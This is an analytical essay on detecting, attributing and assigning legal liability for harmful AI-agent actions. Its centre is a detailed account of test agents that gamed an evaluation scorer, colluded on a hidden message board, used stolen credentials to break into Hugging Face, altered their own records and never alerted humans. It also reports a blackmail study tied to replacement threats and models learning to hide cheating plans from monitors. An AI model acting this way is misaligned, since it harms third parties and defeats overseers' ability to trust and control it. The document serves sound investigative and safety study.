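Defenders usually have more evidence than a single action. They may know which account an agent used, which machines its job involved, and what it did before and after. Each piece of evidence changes the odds that a session is harmful. In the example, the odds start at 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. An alert is 99 times as likely in a harmful session as in a harmless one (0.99 / 0.01), so it multiplies the odds by 99, which makes them 1 to 101.

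Suppose the company also checks whether the agent used a credential that nobody had issued for the job, and this check is as accurate as the first detector and independent of it. If both raise an alert, the odds that the session is harmful become 99 to 101, or about 49%. If a third such check also raises an alert, the chance rises to about 99%. An alarm that requires all three would still catch 97 of the 100 harmful sessions.

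This calculation is weakest in assuming that the checks are independent. An agent repairing a broken server in an emergency might use an unusual account on an unfamiliar machine at three in the morning. All three checks would then raise alerts for the same innocent reason, so the second and third would add very little information.

The Hugging Face case gives some support to combining evidence. The company used an AI model to sort its security alerts and says it detected the break-in by correlating several signals. This was a success against an AI attacker, though the company doesn't report how many false alarms the system raises. METR also found that the agents' messages and snippets of their reasoning were hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context.

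A sequence of steps can reveal harmful intent even when each step has an innocent use. Medusa's operators have a script that exempts a computer's main drive from antivirus scanning, copies gaze.exe into the Windows system folder, checks that it is there and runs it. Administrators sometimes exempt folders from scanning, and they routinely copy and run programs. But they would have little legitimate reason to exempt the whole drive just before installing an unknown program on every machine.

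Attackers can also manipulate the context. When Medusa's operators choose remote-support software that the victim already uses, their activity looks more like normal use. They also switch antivirus protection back on after stealing passwords. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends watching for machine accounts that behave like a very fast and tireless person. Trying to spot harmful agents by their timing may be less useful at a company that uses agents for ordinary work, because it will have many such accounts.

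Reviewers can misjudge what an agent did even when they have a complete record of its actions. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face and described the change as innocent. METR had one AI agent summarise the transcript, and the summary did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reviewer then suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change and the attacking agent might have believed that the owner had too.

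The most useful context is therefore information that neither the user nor the agent can write. An attacker can easily claim to be authorised, but would find it much harder to fake a record, kept outside the agent's reach, of which accounts may change which machines. Such a record would help with the malicious code change, where the owner could have checked who was entitled to use the stolen credentials, but not with the deleted backups, because the administrator's agent had access to that folder.

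### Why a capability test can't replace a payload description

A payload description, such as Blaster's, gives defenders an action, a trigger and a target. A capability test measures how often an agent succeeds at assigned tasks. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* quotes one such assessment, in which GPT-5.6 Sol found several previously unknown flaws in real products, including widely used software. This result is a reason to be careful with Sol, but it doesn't identify a target. A software company would welcome the same result from an agent checking its products.

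Capability tests do show which dangers to take seriously. *CyberDualEval* checks both whether a model refuses and whether its work is correct, using 190 explanations of flaws, 125 proofs of concept and 86 exploits. A model that agrees to write exploits but always writes broken ones is less dangerous than its willingness suggests. If a model repeatedly fails at a task even with good tools and many attempts, defenders have some reason to worry less about that task. But the harness may have caused the failure, as it did when the Toronto worm's model had to install copies without ready-made tools.

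The attack on Hugging Face began during a capability test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a specific flaw to break into a program, and the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and their search for information about how the scorer worked led to the attack. An agent with an impossible task should be scored as failing whether it gave up or helped break into a real company.

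## How can investigators establish what an agent was trying to do?

Investigators can often work out what an agent was trying to do if they have its written reasoning and can rerun it under changed conditions. If they have only a log of its actions, they usually can't, because the same actions can serve several aims. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company first investigated from a log of actions, and outside researchers later read what the agents had written during the break-in.

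### Clues to a malware author's aim

In security analysis, "attribution" means establishing who carried out an attack and why. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2015) describes it as reducing uncertainty on three levels. On the tactical level, analysts work out how the attack was done. On the operational level, they piece together the whole campaign and the kind of attacker who could have run it. On the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and what that person or state hoped to gain. Rid and Buchanan reject the common view of attribution as a technical problem that analysts either can or can't solve.

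Analysts infer a malware author's aim mainly from the target, the code, the tools and the payload. Stuxnet's list of equipment numbers pointed to a particular kind of plant. NotPetya's developers had replaced code that could undo its changes with code that couldn't, which suggested they wanted to destroy data. These clues are useful because they took deliberate effort, as with Stuxnet's check for 33 frequency converter drives.

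The effort put into code is a weaker clue to intent when an agent writes it. An agent can build an elaborate tool in an hour, use it once and move on to a different plan.

| Clue | What it can reveal about a malware author | What remains when an agent improvises |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Whom or what the author wanted to reach | Less, since the agent may have chosen a target because it was within reach |
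| Code | The author's skill, habits and earlier work | Mostly the habits of a model that many people may use |
| Tools | What the author planned for and could afford | Whatever the agent found or wrote on the way |
| Payload | The damage the author wanted | Often nothing, because the damage was a step towards something else |
| Servers and accounts | Who ran the attack | Nearly as much as before |

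Investigators can still use servers and accounts to find the person or company that ran the agent. They may then be able to establish the operator's aim easily from the agent's instructions. But an agent can do things its operator never wanted, so investigators also have to ask what the agent was pursuing when it did them.

### Goals, means and side effects

Intention usually refers to a state of mind, and nobody knows whether language models have minds. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a definition that doesn't depend on the answer. It uses the probabilities an agent assigns to what might happen, a number for how much it values each result (its utility), and the other actions it could have taken. In simplified form, an agent that took action a intended to affect an outcome O if

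EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O fixed as it would be after a).

EU is expected utility, the average value of the results weighted by their probabilities, and the maximum is over the alternative actions a′. The condition means that if O would have turned out the same way whatever the agent did, some alternative would have been at least as good for the agent.

Suppose the agent that deleted the backups to free up space assigned a value of 10 to the free space, −1 to running the command and 0 to the loss of the backups. Deleting the folder was then worth 9 and doing nothing was worth 0. If the space was going to become free anyway, doing nothing would have been worth 10 and the agent would not have deleted the folder, so it intended to free the space. If the company was going to lose its backups anyway but the disk would stay full, doing nothing would still have been worth 0 and the agent would still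 have deleted the folder, so it didn't intend the company to lose its backups.

The agent's goal was to free the space, and removing the folder was its means of doing so. The loss of the company's only backups was a side effect, though the agent might have known it would happen. The calculation gives the same result whether the agent has no idea the backups matter or knows and doesn't care, so an agent may still be to blame for a harm it didn't intend.

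*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) defines intention similarly but applies it to an agent's whole policy. It also shows how to look for intentions in behaviour, by guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the agent still acts to bring it about. Ward and colleagues tried this on language models and on simpler systems that learn from rewards.

Investigators can also break the connection between the action and the outcome, then ask whether the agent would still have acted. For the deleted backups, they could rerun the agent with one change, a note that the folder is on a different disk, so that deleting it would free no space on the full one. Because the agent's choices vary from run to run, they would compare how often it deletes the folder:

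Δ = π(a | g, h) − π(a | g, h′).

h is the original history and h′ is the same history with the note added. If the agent deletes the folder in 60 of 100 runs without the note and 3 of 100 with it, Δ is 0.57, which is good evidence that it deleted the folder to free space. If the note makes no difference, the agent had some other reason or was acting out of habit.

Researchers have already run tests of this kind. In the blackmail study, they removed the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, and the blackmail stopped. Anthropic changed the evidence Mythos 5 saw about whether its targets were real.

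The test can mislead when an agent has two reasons for an action and either would be enough. Removing one then doesn't change what the agent does, so the investigator may wrongly conclude that reason didn't matter. The added note might also make the agent suspect it is being tested. More fundamentally, a language model may not have stable preferences. It may have learned to explore any system it can reach because doing so often helped in training, and it would then explore even when nothing depended on the result. The definitions can cover this case only by counting exploration as something the model values, which doesn't explain why it explores.

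### From an impossible task to Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could break into software. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to use a given flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, from a program. Under the instructions, using any other method would count as failure. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

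From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of supposedly isolated agents, some with large enough budgets to run for days. Late on 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that the flaw it was working on could never give it the flag. It left a request for help in the agents' shared software store, which started a message board there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board, and about 1,200 agents had used it by 13 July, according to METR. Agents had built similar message boards during training since May.

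Within hours, agents on the board had found a way to calculate every flag without breaking into anything. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would examine their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way, so they spent days trying to defeat that check. OpenAI had not set one up, and an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

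A newer agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a larger budget took over PHASEONE10841's notes and handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to swap their impossible targets for easier ones, and others tried to learn how the scorer worked. On 9 July agents broke into a customer's workspace at Modal, a cloud computing company, and so gained more convenient access to the internet.

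The same day, PHASEONE10841 noticed that Hugging Face hosted a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test, and it asked the board for a login. On 10 July an agent called 38148c found working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Early the next morning it uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to reveal internal files, including more credentials. By late afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's servers.

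About 700 agents took part in the attack, and hundreds of them dropped other projects to join. Roughly 95% of the participants were copies of the research model and 5% were copies of Sol. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, and took full control of at least one of the underlying machines. They gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines and started their own program in another. They downloaded four private code repositories, copied private test data, and collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They went from their first command on one worker to high-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

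The attack had lost most of its force before Hugging Face stopped it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Agents kept attacking OpenAI's systems until an alert on 19 July led the company to investigate.

### What Hugging Face could learn from the log

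Hugging Face didn't know who was behind the attack, but from its log of more than 17,000 events it reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. In its disclosure of 16 July, the company correctly stated that AI agents had carried out the attack, and guessed that they ran on a harness built for security research. It could not tell which model they used, but thought it might be a commercial one that somebody had tricked into ignoring its restrictions, or an open-weight one with no restrictions. The company didn't suggest a motive in the disclosure.

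Investigators connected the break-in to OpenAI through ordinary detective work. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that their agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the address of an OpenAI server.

Hugging Face gave a motive only in a later, fuller account. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes this account as covering about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. By then Hugging Face knew the attack had begun during a test, and it inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to the account, so the account isn't independent support for OpenAI's view of the motive.

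### Test solutions or the scorer

OpenAI's technical report also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR's investigators, working with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

METR had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and record every reason they gave:

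| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting credentials or infrastructure for general use | 66 |
| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment or dividing up the work | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

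Since 97 agents mentioned the scorer and 89 mentioned solutions or earlier attempts, at least 86 mentioned both. When limited to one main motive per agent, the model chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. METR's investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. They also warn that the two motives are hard to separate, because an agent could want records of earlier attempts either for the answers or for signs of how the scorer had treated those attempts.

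The attack itself fits both explanations. The agents copied private test data, as someone looking for solutions would, but the same files might have shown how scoring worked. An analyst who knew only the target and the stolen data would probably have guessed that the agents wanted solutions.

The agents' abilities and beliefs are better evidence of their aim. They could calculate any flag, so they didn't need anyone to give them the answer. Many were confident that their tasks were impossible, in which case Hugging Face couldn't have held a proper solution. OpenAI's figures support this, as the 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. If agents joined the attack even though they believed no solution existed, finding one can't have been their main reason.

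The agent that handed out assignments provides something close to a natural test of whether an attack continues once the reason for it is gone. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the ExploitGym targets, which would have let it replace its impossible target with an easier one. After other agents looked for a connection and found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. However, METR adds that the agent's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

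METR's explanation is better for agents with impossible tasks, which dominated the board. It may be wrong for some of the others, and a mixture of motives is more likely than a single one. Investigators could separate the two motives by rerunning agents from just before they joined, telling one group exactly how the scorer works and giving another group records of earlier attempts. Some agents would probably lose interest only if they got both, since either motive alone might have been enough to make them join.

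The distinction affects what a developer should fix. If the agents were trying to get solutions, better protection for answer keys would remove much of the temptation. If they were trying to understand the scorer, removing impossible tasks and telling agents how the scorer works would help more. Neither change would deal fully with the 66 agents that wanted credentials or infrastructure for general use. An agent that collects access because it might be useful has no obvious point at which to stop, unlike one looking for a single file.

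Under both formal definitions, an agent's intentions depend on what it expected its action to achieve, so it doesn't matter that the check was imaginary. These agents expected Hugging Face to help them past a check, and they were wrong about the check and probably wrong about Hugging Face. An investigator who assumed they had accurate information would have struggled to find any sensible motive.

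### Why agents joined when they knew it was out of scope

Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and METR found none that thought it was an intended part of the test. An honest mistake is therefore a poor explanation, unlike in the case of Opus 4.7, which assumed that a real company was part of its exercise.

One agent gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing. Others hoped vaguely to find something useful and share it. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers noted that even if the search failed, the records might contain new ideas, and that it had plenty of budget left to help the others.

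METR describes one agent that refused to take part because it noticed that another agent had probably uploaded harmful datasets and judged this to be malicious. Others refused only certain actions. One had a credential that would have let it shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to do so because of the ethical risk, but kept using other stolen credentials.

In the oddest case, an agent found a way to send email from the workspace at Modal and considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It first asked the board for consent. An agent answering as 38148C refused, saying this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent accepted the veto. Yet an agent using the same name had found the stolen credentials and the way into Hugging Face's servers. These agents could evidently hold back from an action they considered wrong,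 which makes it harder to excuse the attack by claiming they had no sense of limits. But they applied those limits in ways that a person would find hard to follow.

No agent tried to alert a human. METR's search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. Some treated the message board as the proper authority, although the attack was being organised there.

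Training may explain part of this loyalty. OpenAI trains models to share work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes that some also learned to collaborate through improvised channels. In the weeks after the attack, OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that serious unauthorised communication had risen sharply during training. An agent with this habit might join a group project without considering whether the project helped with its own task, and METR saw many agents do this.

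Some agents gave up their own chances for the group. One with a large remaining budget agreed to end its run early so that the others could learn about the scorer. A sacrifice is usually better evidence of a motive than a statement, because the agent gives something up. But this agent believed that it had already spoiled its own chances by seeing the calculated flag, and it wrote that it had little left to lose. It may have acted out of generosity or because it thought it was giving up very little.

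### Does written reasoning give the real reasons?

METR's conclusions depend on the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning they wrote before acting. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found that such reasoning can leave out something that influenced the model. Chen and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, a full explanation would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

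The models could use most of those hints without working anything out. Later in 2025, METR ran a similar experiment with hints that required several steps of reasoning, and the models almost always revealed that they were using them. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that reading a model's reasoning generally exposes misbehaviour better than watching its actions alone, and that longer reasoning is usually more revealing.

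These results suggest that chains of thought are better evidence of an agent's plans than of its motives. An agent can't easily organise a break-in over several days without writing down the steps, but it can act on a trained habit without mentioning it, because it doesn't need to work anything out. Even when an agent does write down a reason, that may not be why it acted. Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that its environment was simulated, but evidence to the contrary did little to change its behaviour.

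The agents in the Hugging Face transcripts were probably more candid in their reasoning than most. They worked hard to deceive the scorer they imagined, but for some reason they seemed to assume that it wouldn't read their reasoning. METR looked for evidence that agents had shaped their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. OpenAI likewise found that the models wrote very openly about their attempts at deception.

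Developers could easily lose this source of evidence. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, and METR suspects that this may be why the agents wrote so openly in them. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat. The model learned to stop mentioning them but often still cheated.

OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring of chains of thought to training and testing. It claims the current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible given how openly the agents wrote, but OpenAI made it when it already knew the attack's warning signs.

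### How good is the evidence about Hugging Face?

METR's records are unusually complete. Besides the roughly 1,300 transcripts, METR had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. To check for gaps, it tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely author for six more. It estimates that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of what agents did on the board. But some agents had altered small parts of their own records, and METR can't rule out changes it didn't notice.

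The investigators got this coverage only for their third visit to OpenAI. For the first two, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, which held only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI supplied the larger set after METR pointed out the gap. METR discovered the altered records only then, so an investigation that ended after the second visit would have missed them.

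The larger set still includes only agents that used the board. Tens of thousands of others ran at the same time and never appeared there. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had harder tasks and when they were allowed to reason for longer. This helps explain which agents took part, but METR's transcripts can't show what agents with equally hard tasks were thinking when they stayed within the rules.

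A more serious weakness is that copies of Sol, the model METR used to read most of the transcripts, had taken part in the attack. Sol produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the three investigators could check only some of it in six days. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so their account may be too favorable to the agents. They also acknowledge that Sol could have deliberately misled them, though they saw no sign of this. A model from another developer would have been a useful check, especially on the 100 transcripts METR used to classify motives.

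The quotations and plain counts are more reliable than the labels. Anyone can judge a quoted line of reasoning, but labeling an agent as mainly trying to get solutions or information about the scorer depends on Sol's interpretation of a long transcript. OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase the rest. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details from the report, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to the conclusions.

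METR agreed with OpenAI that the investigation would not cover whether the agents would have caused more severe harm in other circumstances. The refusal to shut down machines and the vetoed email suggest some restraint, but they are single decisions by agents that had no need to go further. These decisions don't show what the same agents would have done if deleting Hugging Face's data had seemed the only way to pass.

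To test how much the circumstances matter, OpenAI built a new evaluation that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary runs, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the harness and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. This is encouraging for ordinary users, but it doesn't explain why the July agents attacked. To find out, investigators would have to rerun the research model from points in the original transcripts and change what it believed about the scorer. METR had no access to that model. OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted the model and blocked its own researchers from accessing it.

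## Who is responsible in law when nobody wrote the damage?

American judges decided in the Morris worm case that someone who deliberately breaks into computers can be guilty of a crime even if the damage is accidental. The law is harder to apply when an AI agent chooses the break-in as well as the damage, because the main hacking statutes in the United States and Britain are aimed at people who meant to get in or knew they had no permission. Victims can still sue, but lawyers disagree about whether victims should have to prove that the developer was careless.

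### A worm that copied itself too often

In October 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, began writing a worm to demonstrate how weak network security was. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's judgment on his appeal, describes how he tried to keep the worm unobtrusive. He knew that several copies on one machine could crash it, so he made each arriving copy check whether the machine already had one. If the machine responded yes, the new copy normally didn't install itself. But Morris worried that programmers would protect their machines by making them always respond yes, so he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that response.

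Morris had badly underestimated how often the worm would check whether a computer already had a copy. Soon after he released it on 2 November, computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or stopped responding. He and a friend sent anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

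The 1986 version of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking statute, punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes damage and a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that "intentionally" covered the damage too, and a congressional committee's description of the offence as "malicious damage" gave him some support. The judges compared this wording with the 1984 version, which put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. Because Congress put "intentionally" before only the access in 1986, the judges held that prosecutors did not have to prove that Morris intended harm. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

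Morris also argued that he had merely gone beyond the access he already had, because he held accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, but the judges rejected this too. He had used flaws in a mail program instead of sending mail with it, and his worm guessed passwords on machines where he had no account. Another appeals court later took the same view of intent. In *United States v. Sablan*, a 1996 case that Kerr cites in the *New York University Law Review*, the judges rejected the argument that the prosecution had to prove an intention to damage the victim's computer.

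Morris was legally responsible for the harm caused by his miscalculation because he had deliberately sent the worm into other people's machines. The same reasoning would cover someone who sends an AI agent into other people's machines and is surprised by what it does there, but it would not clearly cover someone who meant their agent to stay on their own machines.

### What the statutes require now

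Congress has since rewritten the provision used against Morris. Section 1030(a)(5) of the CFAA now contains three offences:

- **Intentional damage:** knowingly sending a program or command, and so intentionally causing damage without authorisation.
- **Reckless damage:** intentionally gaining access without authorisation, and recklessly causing damage.
- **Damage that merely results:** intentionally gaining access without authorisation, and causing damage and loss.

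The maximum sentence for a first offence is generally ten years for intentional damage, five for reckless damage and one for damage that merely results. The two longer sentences require a further harm, such as losses of at least $5,000. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and unreasonably taking it. Morris could still be convicted of causing damage that merely resulted. He might also be charged with reckless damage, because he knew extra copies could crash a machine and built the check against them for that reason.

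Section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers a person who makes a computer do something in order to get access to programs or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The person need not have a particular computer in mind, so the section can apply to someone who releases a worm. Section 3 covers a person who does something to a computer that they know is unauthorised, and either intends to impair a computer or is reckless about whether they will. Section 3ZA adds heavier penalties for serious damage, for example to human welfare or national security, and also requires intention or recklessness. Britain has no offence of causing such damage without intention or recklessness, though a prosecutor could still charge the unauthorised access.

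The two statutes apply quite differently to four people whose software does damage:

| Person | Meant to get into other people's computers? | Meant to do damage? | Likely position under the hacking statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of ordinary malware | Yes | Yes | Guilty in both countries |
| Criminal directing an agent | Yes | Usually | Guilty, in the US even of some damage that the agent thought of itself |
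| Developer whose test agent breaks out | No | No, though perhaps aware of a risk | Probably not guilty |
| Person releasing a replicating agent with a harmless goal | Depends on how the agent is supposed to spread | No, though perhaps aware of a risk | Guilty of at least unauthorised access if they meant it to enter machines without permission |

Legal responsibility is easiest to establish for a malware author, because the code is evidence of intent. A prosecutor could show a jury Blaster's flood routine, for example.

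A criminal can't escape liability by leaving the details to an agent. The British Act treats causing an act as doing it, and the American one covers anyone who "causes the transmission" of a command. The extortionist who let Claude Code choose which files to steal still meant to steal files. If the agent had also wiped a server he never mentioned, an American prosecutor would need to prove only that the extortionist intended the break-in and that damage resulted. A British prosecutor who charged him with the damage would have to show that he knew the agent might do something like that.

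OpenAI's staff wanted their agents to attack test programs, but nobody appears to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. The American offences of reckless damage and resulting damage both require intentional access to a computer without authorisation, so a prosecutor who can't prove that anyone intended the access can't use them. The British offences have a similar gap, because a company is authorised to run tests on its own machines.

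Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He says in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible* that the company would have to be at least reckless, meaning that it was "substantially certain the crime would occur" and went ahead anyway. This is stricter than the usual meaning of recklessness. A developer who repeated the July test with the same weak isolation would know of a serious risk, but could still say that it wasn't certain of another attack.

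Someone who releases a replicating agent with a harmless goal could still be liable, depending on whether they intended it to access computers without permission. Suppose a student releases an agent to collect old weather records and has it copy itself to any computer with spare capacity. If the student means it to use strangers' computers without asking, the harmless goal is no defence, as in the Morris case. If the student rents ten servers, tells the agent to stay on them, and it breaks into an eleventh, the student didn't intend the access, though they may have suspected it could happen. Recklessness about damage can be enough under both statutes, but recklessness about access isn't enough for their main offences, so the statutes are weakest where an agent decides for itself to break in.

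Prosecutors might find evidence of the student's intent in the harness. The researchers who built the Toronto worm wrote tools for installing copies on captured machines, and anyone who released an agent with similar tools could hardly claim that they didn't expect it to spread.

### Who did the accessing?

An American appeals court has ruled on a milder version of this problem, in a case about shopping. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can look for products on Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products off the site, and Perplexity had declined to label the assistant's visits, which would have let Amazon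 block them. Amazon sued under the CFAA and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the judges held that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user operating it had accessed Amazon's computers and Perplexity hadn't. The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour, because they worried that Amazon's argument could make ordinary users criminals.

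*Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the lower court.

The ruling helps prosecutors pursue a criminal who directs an agent. A coding agent that runs on the criminal's computer and uses a model hosted elsewhere is set up much like Comet, so the criminal would be the one gaining access. The ruling helps much less with OpenAI's agents, because no customer was directing them and they connected to Hugging Face without going through anyone's browser. Ropes & Gray warns that a court may reach a different result when an agent contacts another company's servers directly.

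If OpenAI's agents were tools too, OpenAI was presumably the one using them. That might settle who gained access, but not whether anyone did so intentionally. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, points out that the judges never had to consider an agent's intentions. The judges also expressly said that Perplexity might still be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including under tort law, which lets people sue for harm done to them.

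In a comment published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, worries that if a software company does enough to help its users, it will at some undefined point become the legally responsible party. Developers might not know whether they have reached that point until someone sues them.

### Was the developer careless?

Most American lawsuits over accidental harm are for negligence. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said at a panel reported in *Panel* (Keith, 2026) that lawyers will pursue the company rather than the model. He said a victim must show that the company had a duty to take care, that it didn't take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises. The victim doesn't have to show what the agent intended, because the claim concerns the company's conduct.

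The victim would have to bring most such claims under ordinary tort law. The CFAA allows civil suits, but it excludes claims for negligently designed software.

Which precautions count as reasonable depends on what the company could have foreseen. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Straits Times that some lawyers would ask whether the company had been negligent or whether the event was an unavoidable accident that nobody could have predicted. Calo thinks OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent in its defense, but that later defendants won't have that option. He said proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

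American courts sometimes express carelessness as an inequality, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs. Suppose each of the six cost its victims $1 million. A precaution that would have prevented them all was worth taking if it cost less than $6 million, and closing an internet connection that nobody meant to leave open would surely have cost less than that. But a court has to use the value of P that the company could have estimated beforehand, and Anthropic's earlier tests had given no warning.

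In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, sees proof as the main difficulty with negligence. He points out that a victim would have to establish what reasonable care means for a frontier model, when developers themselves can't verify that a model will behave. The developer also holds most of the evidence, and even METR had to tell OpenAI that transcripts were missing.

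Weil wrote in late July that OpenAI's precautions were "not obviously careless". Evidence that has emerged since makes a negligence claim look stronger. Agents had been building message boards during OpenAI's training runs since May. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes an attack in May on RubyGems, a library of software packages. Independent researchers later attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI has said that it is investigating. These incidents count against the company only if its staff noticed them at the time or should have.

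### Keeping a tiger

Weil would remove the need to prove carelessness. Tort law already imposes strict liability on people who use explosives, spray crops from aircraft or keep wild animals, because these activities are dangerous even when done carefully. If a tiger escapes and mauls someone, its owner is liable even if the cage was well built. Weil thinks developing frontier AI belongs in the same category, and that the Hugging Face attack shows why. The agents attacked even though OpenAI had written rules against such conduct, trained its models to follow them and restricted the models' network access.

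Under strict liability, the developer, rather than the court, has to estimate P, the probability of harm in Hand's inequality. A company that will have to pay for every break-in has a reason to find out how likely one is and to spend money on the cheapest ways of reducing that risk.

The comparison with wild animals has a weakness, because people use many AI agents for ordinary work such as answering email. Common law traditionally treats domestic animals differently, making a dog's owner strictly liable only if the owner knew that particular dog was dangerous. An AI office assistant with a few permissions is more like a domestic animal, while a model trained to be persistent, told to break into software and stripped of its safety filters is more like a wild one. Courts could make the rule depend on such differences, but they would again have to examine what the developer knew, which strict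 liability was supposed to avoid.

Another objection is cost. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers who failed to take reasonable care. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that such rules would take time and money away from keeping America's lead in AI. If liability for carelessness has this problem, strict liability would make it worse. But Hugging Face also had to pay for its clean-up, so leaving the law unchanged would leave that cost with the victim.

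Weil himself points out that the threat of a lawsuit won't deter a company from risking more damage than it could ever pay for. He would require developers to carry insurance, and would start the requirement when they use a model internally because OpenAI's agents attacked during a test. For risks too large to insure, he would have courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents, in proportion to how much worse those accidents could have been. Courts would then need to estimate harm that didn't happen, and in cases involving AI agents they would largely be guessing.

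### The bouncer and the agent's motive

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable, even if it had hired and trained that person carefully. Weil explains that this rule doesn't currently apply to AI agents, which are neither employees nor legal persons with duties of their own.

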